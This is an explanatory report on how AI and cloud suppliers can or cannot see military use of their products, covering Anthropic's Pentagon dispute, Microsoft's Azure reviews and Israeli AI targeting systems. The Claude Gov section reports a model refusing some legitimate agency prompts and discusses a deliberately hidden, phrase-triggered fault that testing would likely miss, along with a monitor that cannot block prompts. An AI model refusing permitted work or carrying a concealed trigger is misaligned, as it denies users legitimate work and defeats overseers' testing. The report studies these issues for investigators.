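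The removal order may matter more to investigators than the dispute that led to it. The department issued it less than a week after the strike on Minab. Judge Lin describes it as requiring staff to remove Claude from the department's systems by a deadline. She mentions no duty to keep the prompts, outputs and risk scores, though other rules may require it. Anthropic presumably still has its own copy of the model, but it never had those records, so it couldn't replace them if someone deleted them.

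### A model on somebody else's machine

Anthropic's part in a military deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. To run the model, the customer needs the weights and software that feeds prompts through them. When an analyst types a question, the software turns the text into numbers, does a long calculation with the weights and turns the result back into text. All of this happens on the machines that hold the weights and requires no contact with the developer, so a prompt reaches the developer only if someone builds a channel to send it.

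The same goes for switching the model off. A supplier could write software that stops working when it can't reach the company's servers, as some office programs do when a licence runs out. In his memo on Anthropic, the only analysis behind the designation that Judge Lin reviewed, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. She found nothing in the government's record explaining how it could.

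A deployed model is static, which rules out the "drift" Michael also warned of, in which Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one, but the model's weights stay the same. To change them, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department then tests and installs in place of the old one.

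If the records identify the model version, an investigator can rule out that anyone at Anthropic quietly edited it between the strike and the investigation. But the material around the model can change on any day. An integrator can place standing instructions in front of every prompt, such as "list any mention of weapons first", and a search tool can supply different documents from one week to the next. Either could change the model's answer, and both are on the customer's side.

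The risk scores come from a monitor. Such monitors are typically separate, smaller programs that read each prompt and score how likely it is to involve harm. On Anthropic's commercial service, safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor only records the score and can't block a prompt or change the answer.

Even someone who could read the scores would learn less from them than the name suggests. A unit that studies rocket workshops would routinely produce high scores because the calls it translates are about rockets. In the hypothetical workshop case, a prompt that mentioned "launch tubes" would probably score high whether or not the translation was right. The scores might still help an investigator find relevant prompts, and with the times attached, they could narrow several million prompts to a few hundred. But the department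 or its contractor would have to access the scores, since Anthropic can't.

Judge Lin calls the usage policy a purely contractual limit. Anthropic can end the contract over a violation, but it first has to find out about it, and it can't access the deployed system or see how it is used. The partners whose platforms carry Claude agreed to the policy, but many of the people who type the prompts work for the government. If an analyst broke the rules, Anthropic would probably have to hear of it from a customer or contractor with good reasons to keep quiet.

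### How good the evidence is

Judge Lin's account of the technology rests mostly on written declarations by two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector. She decided the case without a trial, treating the facts as "undisputed" because the other side offered no evidence against them. The term doesn't mean that an independent engineer inspected the network and confirmed the executives' statements.

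The account still deserves considerable trust, because the government had strong reasons to contradict it and was well placed to do so. The government's original case depended on Anthropic having a way into the systems, which the department and its contractors run. Michael told the court about an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim that the audit had found any. By the summer, it had backed away from the argument about backdoors.

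The finding that Anthropic has no *direct* view of how the department uses Claude does not rule out indirect ones. The department sends the company feedback and requests, and Anthropic's staff talk to contractors. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while speaking to a software vendor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record link the company's concerns to the capture of Venezuela's president. Judge Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the ethics or legality of the operation, or something else. A company can learn from a conversation like this that the military used its model somewhere in an operation, but the conversation is a poor substitute for a log.

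Judge Lin's findings also leave open whether Anthropic receives usage totals. In July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, which caps spending but doesn't show how much anyone used Claude. If the partners pay Anthropic according to use, their payments would give it a rough monthly figure for usage. An investigator should ask for that figure.

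### Influence through training

A developer that can't see a deployed model has still decided much of how it behaves, and this helped the government win the second case. On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

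Training adjusts a model's weights until it tends to give the answers its developer wants, and every copy of those weights keeps that behavior. If Anthropic trained a future version to refuse questions about drone swarms, that version would refuse them even on an isolated network, without any signal from the company. The majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to a Reuters report in Defense News. Refusals caused a smaller problem in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the general commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and Judge Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice.

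The department and outside cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with set baselines and with human responses. Tests like these find common faults much more easily than rare ones. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has a chance of

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

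or about 10 percent, of catching it even once. A fault that someone had hidden on purpose, so that it appeared only after a particular phrase, would be harder still to find. Judge Rao's remark at the May hearing, which Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes, was that "This is a fundamental black box."

Judge Lin had considered the same worry a month before the D.C. Circuit ruled. She pointed out that the government had no evidence that its testing would miss a fault introduced by Anthropic, and that the department controls when it installs a new version. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining issue was trust. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, on the "very real prospect of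 new red lines". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander could reasonably worry about this even if the supplier is honest.

The courts also applied different laws, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. The law in Judge Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The other law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of neighbouring words such as "sabotage" to mean deceptive acts, which would exclude a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would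 have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

For an investigator, the two rulings are largely compatible. The majority's argument concerns what a developer does before delivery and gives no reason to think the company can see anything afterwards. Anthropic could probably use existing or new tests to explain how a particular version of Claude tends to handle an ambiguous Arabic word, but it couldn't tell whether an analyst gave Claude that word on a particular night.

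The appeal also suggests that the department itself had an incomplete view of how Claude was used. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Hegseth wanted a clean break to avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by each main contractor. A full list of those uses would have made the examination much quicker. Contractors' trade associations told Judge Lin that member companies had no clear guidance on how to handle products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

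The ruling may discourage other suppliers from asking for more access. The majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. A company that insisted on seeing prompts or auditing logs would also be disputing contract terms, and might reasonably fear being excluded too.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the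 government had already appealed against Judge Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A reversal in either court could change who may sell to the Pentagon without letting any supplier see the prompts.

### What OpenAI's and Google's terms would have to include

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that none of the department's many other vendors had raised the same concerns. His January instruction covers every AI contract, so OpenAI's and Google's agreements should contain "any lawful use" or something close to it. That phrase covers what the customer may do with a model. Other terms determine what a supplier could tell an investigator: where the model runs, whether company staff can see how people use it, and who may audit it.

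The California case gives limited information about OpenAI's arrangement. OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei reportedly dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". His company, Anthropic, had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his judgment is weak evidence. It would be more useful to know where the layer runs and who can read its records. Anthropic receives no information from Claude Gov's risk-score monitor, which is also a safety layer.

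A security clearance makes a person eligible for access, but someone still has to grant that access. A promise that cleared company staff will support a system therefore doesn't guarantee that they can see how it is used. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the department granted after 18 months of vetting, and still couldn't see the prompts. Even an engineer who did see a troubling prompt could not lawfully describe it to uncleared colleagues or to a journalist, so the company's managers might not learn of it.

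What a supplier can see depends largely on whose servers the model runs on. A supplier that runs the servers itself could log the prompts, although the contract may forbid its staff to read them or the customer may hold the encryption keys. The details of any audit rights matter as much. An auditor who sees only totals might notice that a unit licensed for logistics work was sending 40,000 audio files a night, but would need the files to find out what was in them.

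The table applies these points to the kinds of promise a supplier might make about classified work.

| Promise | What the supplier would see |
|---|---|
| The contract prohibits certain uses | Nothing |
| A monitor scores prompts on the customer's network | Nothing, unless the customer shares the scores |
| The customer pays according to use | Totals |
| The supplier runs the servers | Totals, and prompts if the contract and encryption allow it |
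| Cleared company staff support the system | Whatever the customer shows them |
| The supplier may audit | Prompts or totals, if the customer kept them and the audit terms cover them |

An agreement could combine several of these, and a company could publicly call most of them "oversight". Anyone comparing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic should therefore check for a clause on logs before looking at the list of prohibited uses.

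### Models that anyone can download

When a model's weights are downloadable, there may be no agreement to compare. An army can run a downloaded model, such as one of the Arabic speech models that Sullivan and colleagues tested, for years on a computer with no outside connection. The website that hosts a file can count downloads, but one download may serve a thousand machines, and a contractor may have downloaded the file for the army. If the licence restricts how people use the model, the developer is in the same position as Anthropic with its usage policy, except that it may not know who the customer is.

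Open models have one advantage for outside investigators. If investigators learn which model a unit used and obtain the recording of a call, they can download the same model and rerun the call. Nobody could do this with Claude Gov without help from Anthropic or the government.

The unit may have altered its copy, though. Operators often train a downloaded model further on their own material, or compress it by rounding its weights to fit on a smaller machine. Either change can affect the output. An investigator who ran the workshop call through the public version might get "pipes" when the unit's copy had produced "launch tubes".

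## What Microsoft's reviews of Israeli military use found in its own records

Microsoft was much better able than Anthropic to find out how a military used its products, because the Israeli military kept some of its data on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft reviewed that use twice in 2025. In May it reported finding no evidence of harm. In September, after journalists had told it where to look, it found enough to cut off some services. Both times it relied on its employees and its own records and did not read what the military had stored. Like a scientific study, the reviews should be judged by the question Microsoft set, the evidence it used and what it could have missed.

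### The first review

Microsoft (2025) published the results of the first review on 15 May in an unsigned statement. It had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm for further fact-finding, and the work included interviews with dozens of employees. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service. Biesecker and colleagues noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or release its report, and did not answer when they asked whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military.

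Microsoft admitted that the review did not cover customers' own servers, which it cannot see into, or the government cloud that other companies provide to the ministry. The gap left by customers' own servers may be large, since about a third of the military's purchases were for isolated networks, according to leaked purchase records in +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*.

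The statement also didn't define "harm", as more than 60 shareholders complained in a filing quoted by Windows Central. Suppose a unit translates a call on Azure, and the military's own targeting software uses the text to suggest a building for attack. Microsoft's products may have contributed to harm if supplying the translation counts, but did none if only the suggestion does. Microsoft said that militaries typically use their own or defence contractors' software for such operations, and that it had not provided any to the ministry. That may well be true, and it is consistent with what an Israeli officer told the Associated Press, that analysts cross-check material from Azure with in-house targeting systems.

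Another weakness of interviewing employees is that the people who know most may be unable or unwilling to talk. An engineer with an Israeli security clearance might know what a unit stores but be forbidden to tell a lawyer from headquarters. Arab News relays a Guardian report that the May finding rested on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, and that executives in the United States later began to doubt them. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) summarises a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that the company later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters.

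### The second review

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days later the company announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft said the article had raised additional and precise allegations. Such allegations are much easier to investigate than the general question of whether anyone has harmed people with Azure, because a lawyer who has the name of a unit, a country and a type of file can go straight to the relevant accounts.

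Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message from the company's president to employees on 25 September, gave the first results. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and other messages. They found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, the accounts through which a customer buys a set of cloud services.

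This finding is narrower than many accounts suggest. Smith did not write that the reviewers had determined what the Dutch storage contained. But IPJC (2026), an advocacy group, states in a shareholder proposal that Microsoft confirmed the Guardian's claims about stored surveillance data. Microsoft may have been more direct in private. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* cites sources who said the company told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated Microsoft's terms by storing the surveillance data on Azure.

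Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026, as Davies and Abraham reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (2026). In Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company wrote that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. It added that neither Microsoft, Covington nor any outside technical firm had accessed the ministry's content during the investigation. The company also set out five follow-up steps:

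1. Strengthen the review it carries out before signing national security contracts.
2. Look more closely at how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US.
3. Review its usage policies periodically, and when circumstances change.
4. Give employees more guidance on those policies.
5. Give employees more ways to raise concerns.

Microsoft had already announced some of these steps in November 2025. *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) described a new reporting channel and work on pre-contract reviews. The steps could help the company ask better questions before a sale and hear sooner from worried employees, but none would let it see what a customer stores or what happens on the customer's own servers.

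Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026) objects that the summary is five pages long, concerns one contract and gives no insight into the methodology. The last objection is slightly overstated, because Microsoft did name the kinds of records it used. But it did not disclose how many subscriptions the reviewers checked or how they chose which emails to read, so outsiders cannot judge how likely the reviewers were to find other misuse.

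| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Results | May 2025 | September 2025, final summary June 2026 |
| Question | Did anyone use Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or break its terms? | Did a military unit store calls from mass surveillance on Azure? |
| Reviewers | Microsoft and an unnamed firm | Covington & Burling and a consulting firm |
| Evidence | Employee interviews and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, among other records |
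| Finding | No evidence of either | Evidence for "elements" of the allegations |

### What metering data can show

The reviewers could find the Dutch storage without opening a file because Microsoft meters what its customers use. Cloud companies typically bill for storage by volume and time, for transcription by the hour of audio, for translation by the character, and for language models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Each charge is tied to a subscription and usually to a region. The records could therefore show how many terabytes an account held in the Netherlands in July and how many hours of audio it transcribed that month.

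Journalists had some figures of this kind before Microsoft published its first findings. In February 2025 Mednick and colleagues reported, from internal company information, that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI had peaked in March 2024 at nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13,600 terabytes. Its use of Microsoft's computing servers rose by almost two thirds in the first two months of the war.

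The leaked records that +972 Magazine describes show a much smaller rise in the use of AI services by the same month, to 64 times the earlier level. Both figures may be right. The magazine measures from the month before the war and the news agency from an earlier period, and the two sets of records may not cover the same services. The starting level can greatly change the multiple. If one army's use of transcription rises from 10 to 2,000 hours a month, that is a 200-fold increase, while a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 hours in another army is only a doubling, although both now transcribe the same amount. Investigators should therefore ask for the number of hours used.

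In the first year of the war, translation made up about half of the military's average monthly consumption of Microsoft's AI services, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. The military also bought speech-to-text and document analysis. An agency that processes intercepted calls would buy this mix, but so might one that translates captured documents and questions prisoners. The records don't show what the units did with the tools.

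Metering data can also disprove a denial if it is broad enough. After the August report, the Israeli military's spokesperson told +972 Magazine that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. That statement is very hard to reconcile with Microsoft's records of the ministry's storage and AI use. The same records couldn't have shown whether a narrower denial was true, such as a claim that the storage held no intercepted calls.

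### How much audio fits in 11,500 terabytes

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that leaked documents suggest the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The magazine equates this with about 200 million hours of audio. A terabyte is 10¹² bytes and a byte is 8 bits, so the number of hours is

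terabytes × 10¹² × 8 / (bits per second × 3,600)

At 128 kilobits per second, this gives

11,500 × 10¹² × 8 / (128,000 × 3,600) ≈ 200 million hours

That rate is common for compressed music. Speech needs less, and at 32 kilobits per second the same space would hold about 800 million hours, four times as many. The calculation also assumes that all of the data is audio. If it were drone video at 5 megabits per second, it would come to about 5 million hours and might include no phone calls.

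Nobody has publicly confirmed the contents, or how much of the total belongs to Unit 8200. +972 Magazine says the unit's share is impossible to determine because dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft. The Irish Examiner's sources put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, which would be about 140 million hours at the higher rate and 560 million at the lower one. Microsoft has not published a figure.

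The total could still help to show whether the surveillance was targeted or indiscriminate. +972 Magazine reported that before Unit 8200 used Azure, it could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. If there were 50,000 suspects and all 200 million hours were their calls, that would be 4,000 hours each, or about three hours a day from the beginning of 2022 to July 2025. If the calls were stored at 32 kilobits per second, the same amount of data would hold more than twelve hours a day for each suspect. So if most of the data was phone calls, it must have included far more people than the old list of suspects. An investigator could draw this conclusion by checking the file types, without listening to any of the recordings.

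### What "no evidence found" is worth

A review that finds nothing should reassure us only as far as it would have found something if there had been something to find. Let p be the probability of misuse before the review, and d the chance that the review would detect misuse if it existed. If we assume that the reviewers never raise a false alarm, then after they find nothing the probability of misuse is

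p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If the starting probability of misuse, p, is 50 percent, a review that finds no misuse lowers it only to 47 percent if the review had a 10 percent chance of detecting misuse, and to 9 percent if it had a 90 percent chance. The table shows the results for other starting values of p. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how likely Microsoft's reviews were to detect misuse.

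| Probability of misuse before the review | After, if d = 10% | After, if d = 50% | After, if d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |

The isolated networks limit d. Suppose that a third of the military's use took place there and that misuse was equally likely everywhere. A flawless review of everything else would then have had a two-in-three chance of finding a single case of misuse. If it found nothing, a 50 percent probability of misuse would fall to 25 percent. The May review's chance of finding misuse was probably lower, because a military has good reason to put its most sensitive work on isolated networks and interviews are not a flawless method.

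IPJC argues that Microsoft may be unable to identify other violations, because its first review missed this one, but a single miss is not much data. Suppose we began by considering every value of d, the chance that a review finds a violation that occurred, equally likely. Our average estimate of d would be 50 percent, and one miss would lower it to 33 percent. If we then thought there was a 50 percent chance of another violation, a review that found "no evidence" would lower that chance to 40 percent. Without the earlier miss, the same finding would have lowered it to 33 percent.

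Microsoft's reviewers missed thousands of terabytes in a foreign data centre, which must be among the easiest things to notice in billing records. A smaller use would be harder to spot. If a unit translated a few hundred calls to plan one airstrike, the bill would barely change. Microsoft could test its reviewers by setting up imitation cases of misuse, large and small, in dummy accounts and counting how many they find. It could then publish an estimate of the detection rate, d, whenever it reports finding no evidence of misuse.

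In the second review, Covington investigated the storage of surveillance data but didn't retest Microsoft's May finding that it had no evidence of harm. Intelligence sources told the Guardian and its partners that the stored calls had helped to plan airstrikes, but Microsoft's published findings don't confirm this or rule it out. Microsoft neither repeated nor withdrew the May finding in its June 2026 summary.

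### Why Microsoft did not open the files

Smith based the second review on the principles that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that it respects its customers' privacy. Because of the second principle, Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. He argued that protecting privacy has business value because customers need to trust the service.

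There are good arguments for not reading a customer's files. Hospitals, banks and other governments use the same cloud, and they would all have a reason to leave if a newspaper article were enough to make Microsoft do so. If the archive was what the Guardian's sources described, opening it would also have let even more strangers listen to people's private calls.

But Smith was defending the customer's privacy, and the people in any recordings had no contract with Microsoft and no say in the matter. +972 Magazine notes that the documents summarising a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive and Unit 8200's commander did not mention Palestinians. Investor Advocates for Social Justice argues that a company should not have to rely on investigative journalists to expose misuse, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access. Human Rights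 Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) says that companies should make heightened checks in conflict zones under the UN's principles on business and human rights, which Microsoft endorses. Human Rights Watch and five other organisations asked Microsoft to review every contract it has with Israel's military and government.

Microsoft may have been right not to examine the content, but saying in May that it had not done so would have told the public more than saying it had found "no evidence".

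There are several options between reading everything and reading nothing. Microsoft tried the mildest one when it invited the ministry to show that its use of the disabled services was consistent with the terms. It did so only after deciding to suspend the services, and the June summary does not disclose the ministry's reply, if there was one.

Another option is to approve requests one at a time. Microsoft did this in the weeks after 7 October 2023, when it gave the Israeli government emergency help with hostage rescues and approved some requests while refusing others. It presumably had to learn what each request was for. It could do the same for unusual orders, such as a customised storage area for an intelligence agency, but not for millions of translations.

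With the customer's consent, an auditor whom both sides trust could open a random sample of files. The sample needn't be large. If 10 percent of the files were civilians' calls, the chance that 50 randomly chosen files would include at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

or more than 99 percent. The hard part is making sure that the sample really is random and that the customer hasn't removed anything first. The auditor would also need a way to tell a civilian's call from a suspect's, and might have to take the customer's word for it.

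A less intrusive version would be a program that runs inside the customer's account and reports only the number, type and length of the files. That might be enough to show that an archive this large could not contain only suspects' calls. The program would fail if the customer encrypted the files and kept the key.

All of these depend on the customer's cooperation. A spy agency would probably refuse whether or not it had anything to hide, so a refusal is weak evidence of misuse. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, when the supplier can still decline the business. Microsoft could use its new pre-contract reviews for this, though it has not announced that it will.

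### When the customer leaves

A customer can also move its data to another provider. According to the Irish Examiner's sources, Unit 8200 transferred the archive out of the Netherlands in early August 2025, within days of the Guardian's article, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If they are right about the timing, the data had probably been moved before Covington began work and certainly before Microsoft disabled anything. Even if Microsoft had decided to override its privacy principle and open the files, they might no longer have been there. If the new location was outside the European Union, the data also became harder for European regulators to reach.

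However, moving 8,000 terabytes in a week would mean sending about 106 gigabits per second continuously, and a transfer that large leaves traces. Cloud companies usually measure outgoing data because they charge for it, so Microsoft's metering should show when the data left and how much there was. In the June summary, the company cited only public reporting that the ministry apparently planned to transfer the data to a competitor.

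The suspension may not have changed much for the military. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports that an Israeli security official told the Associated Press it would do "no damage" to operational capabilities. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from shifting the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. If that happened, Microsoft would still have the metering data, and a sudden rise in storage or transcription under another subscription might reveal the move.

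That becomes less likely as the military moves to other cloud providers. According to the Globes report that The Decoder summarises, the defence ministry's computing units have already moved large parts of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and Microsoft may be left mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. An investigator following the archive from one company to the next would need Microsoft's records up to August 2025 and the new provider's records from then on, and would have to match them by date and size.

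## Leaks and insider accounts

An investigator needs the legal power to demand records from two cloud companies in order to compare them. Journalists lack that power, but they have revealed more than any supplier about what armed forces do with commercial AI. An army can stop a supplier's engineers from seeing its data, but some of its own officers have told journalists what they did with it.

For an earlier report on Israeli purchases from Microsoft, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine obtained commercial records from Israel's defence ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, so he could compare the buyer's papers with the seller's. He also reported that Microsoft staff worked alongside army units to help them adopt the products. Some of those employees may have seen uses that the company's billing records don't show. Officials occasionally confirm the general picture. In a 2024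 presentation that Fortune (2025) describes, Col. Racheli Dembinsky, the Israeli military's top information technology officer, credited AI with making its operations in Gaza much more effective. A screen behind her showed the logos of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's cloud services.

The table compares what reporters had to go on in three cases.

| Case | People who spoke | Documents | Response |
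|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200's archive of calls | 11, from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence | Internal Microsoft files | Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians |
| Lavender | Six Israeli intelligence officers | A commander's book, and footage and slides of another commander's lecture | The military denied that AI selects targets |
| The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro | Two people "with knowledge of the situation" | None mentioned | Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation |

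### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200 used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls. The Guardian had obtained Microsoft files. +972 Magazine usually makes clear whether a statement comes from a document or a person, so readers can judge the two separately.

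The documents are strongest on the business relationship. They cover the meeting in late 2021 between Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Yossi Sariel, who then commanded the unit. Nadella called the partnership "critical". One file describes daily contact between the two sides' engineers. In 2023, Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The Guardian reported that the unit told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. In its published reply, Microsoft disputes claims about what its leaders knew but doesn't call the files forgeries.

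According to the magazine, the files do not appear to contain an explicit statement of the project's ultimate goal. It was Israeli sources who described the ambition to store "a million calls an hour". The claim that people at Microsoft understood what they were storing rests largely on one intelligence source, who said that executives of the Israeli subsidiary learned that the unit had run out of server space and that the unit's files were audio. "It's pretty clear what it is," the source said, but the source was inferring what the executives had concluded. Microsoft replied that the unit had wanted to test the security of its cloud, that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only 10 minutes, and that the company had never been aware of anyone using its services to collect civilians' calls. Staff in Israel could have guessed what the audio was without anyone telling headquarters.

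Three Israeli intelligence sources said that officers had used the archive over the previous two years to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. The magazine cites no document for this, and the sources' published statements don't identify a specific strike or explain what an officer did with the calls. "Plan" might mean that a recording led the unit to a target, or that someone used recent calls to work out who was in the building next to a target. Of the five questions, the sources answer the second (did anyone use the tool?) for the campaign as a whole, and only hint at an answer to the third, about the task.

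An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wants to arrest someone but lacks a good enough reason, the archive is where "they find the excuse". If so, a call can appear in a person's file as the grounds for an arrest that somebody had already decided on. An investigator who found a machine-translated call at the top of such a file would naturally but wrongly think that it had prompted the arrest.

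Microsoft had denied knowing of any such surveillance, but within two months it found evidence in its own records for "elements" of the reporting and cut off some services. That evidence concerned storage and AI services, so the link to airstrikes still depends on the three sources.

### Lavender, The Gospel and Where's Daddy?

Sixteen months earlier, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) had described a chain of Israeli targeting software, based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had all served in the Gaza war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Lavender scores people on traits that known militants share, such as their contacts and how often they change phones, and it has scored almost everyone in Gaza. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracks the people Lavender has flagged and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family's home. The Gospel, or Habsora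 in Hebrew, marks buildings instead of people.

Newspapers have repeated three of the article's figures many times, and each needs some care.

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that this was the peak and that the number changed with the rating the army required. On days with too few targets, he said, the army lowered the threshold. The figure counts people marked, not people killed. The four officers' agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have relied on the same source. Suppose that each had a 20 percent chance of getting the number wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all four were wrong would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. If all four had read the number on the same slide, and the slide had a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the chance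 that all four were wrong would be 20 percent.

The 20-second figure comes only from B. and describes his own work. He spent 20 seconds per target checking that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a woman's voice meant a mistake. He did dozens of these checks a day. Sixty would take only 20 minutes, so this was plainly just one stage, and B. said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the expected harm to civilians. It is therefore wrong to say that officers approved a whole strike in 20 seconds. B.'s account is arguably worse than that claim, because he did not use the 20 seconds to check whether the man was a militant.

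The third figure is Lavender's accuracy of 90 percent. According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and about two weeks into the war the army approved its general use on the strength of the result. The size of the sample is not the problem. With 300 people, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034

or about 3 percentage points. It matters more what the staff counted as correct. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people who checked the sample were equally loose, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct result.

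Lowering the threshold also changes the list's accuracy. In an invented example, 10,000 people score above the original threshold, and 90 percent of them are militants. The army then lowers the threshold and adds another 10,000 people, 60 percent of whom are militants. The list now contains 5,000 mistakes instead of 1,000, and its accuracy is 75 percent, even though the original check was sound. An investigator who could obtain only one document about Lavender might do well to ask for that check, with the definition and the threshold the staff used.

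### The military's reply

The Israeli military told Abraham that its AI systems are "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination" and that an analyst must independently examine every target. In a longer statement, the military (IDF 2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says that nobody may treat a person as a target merely because he is in the database, and it calls the claim that the tools select targets autonomously "completely false". The military last updated the statement in October 2026 and has not withdrawn any of this.

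Much of the reply concerns rules, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be true if officers broke the rules. The denial of autonomous selection only partly answers B.'s account, which was that a person approved each target but added nothing. The accounts directly contradict each other on whether officers were allowed to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the underlying intelligence. The officers said that the army had allowed this, and the IDF says that its regulations do not permit it. The order in force in late October 2023 would help to show which is right. The IDF's statement describes its procedure without publishing it, and refers to the regulations "in force" although it dates from eight months after the events.

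Good evidence supports the officers' claim that the software rates people. Abraham obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, who described a machine that compares people with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He stressed that people make the final decisions. The machine he described is much more like Lavender than an ordinary database.

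Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, side with the military on how much the tools matter. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes their view that using Lavender and The Gospel is only "a very preliminary" part of the process. That may accurately describe the sequence, but it's a poor argument that the tools have little influence, because software that comes first determines whom the analysts look at afterwards.

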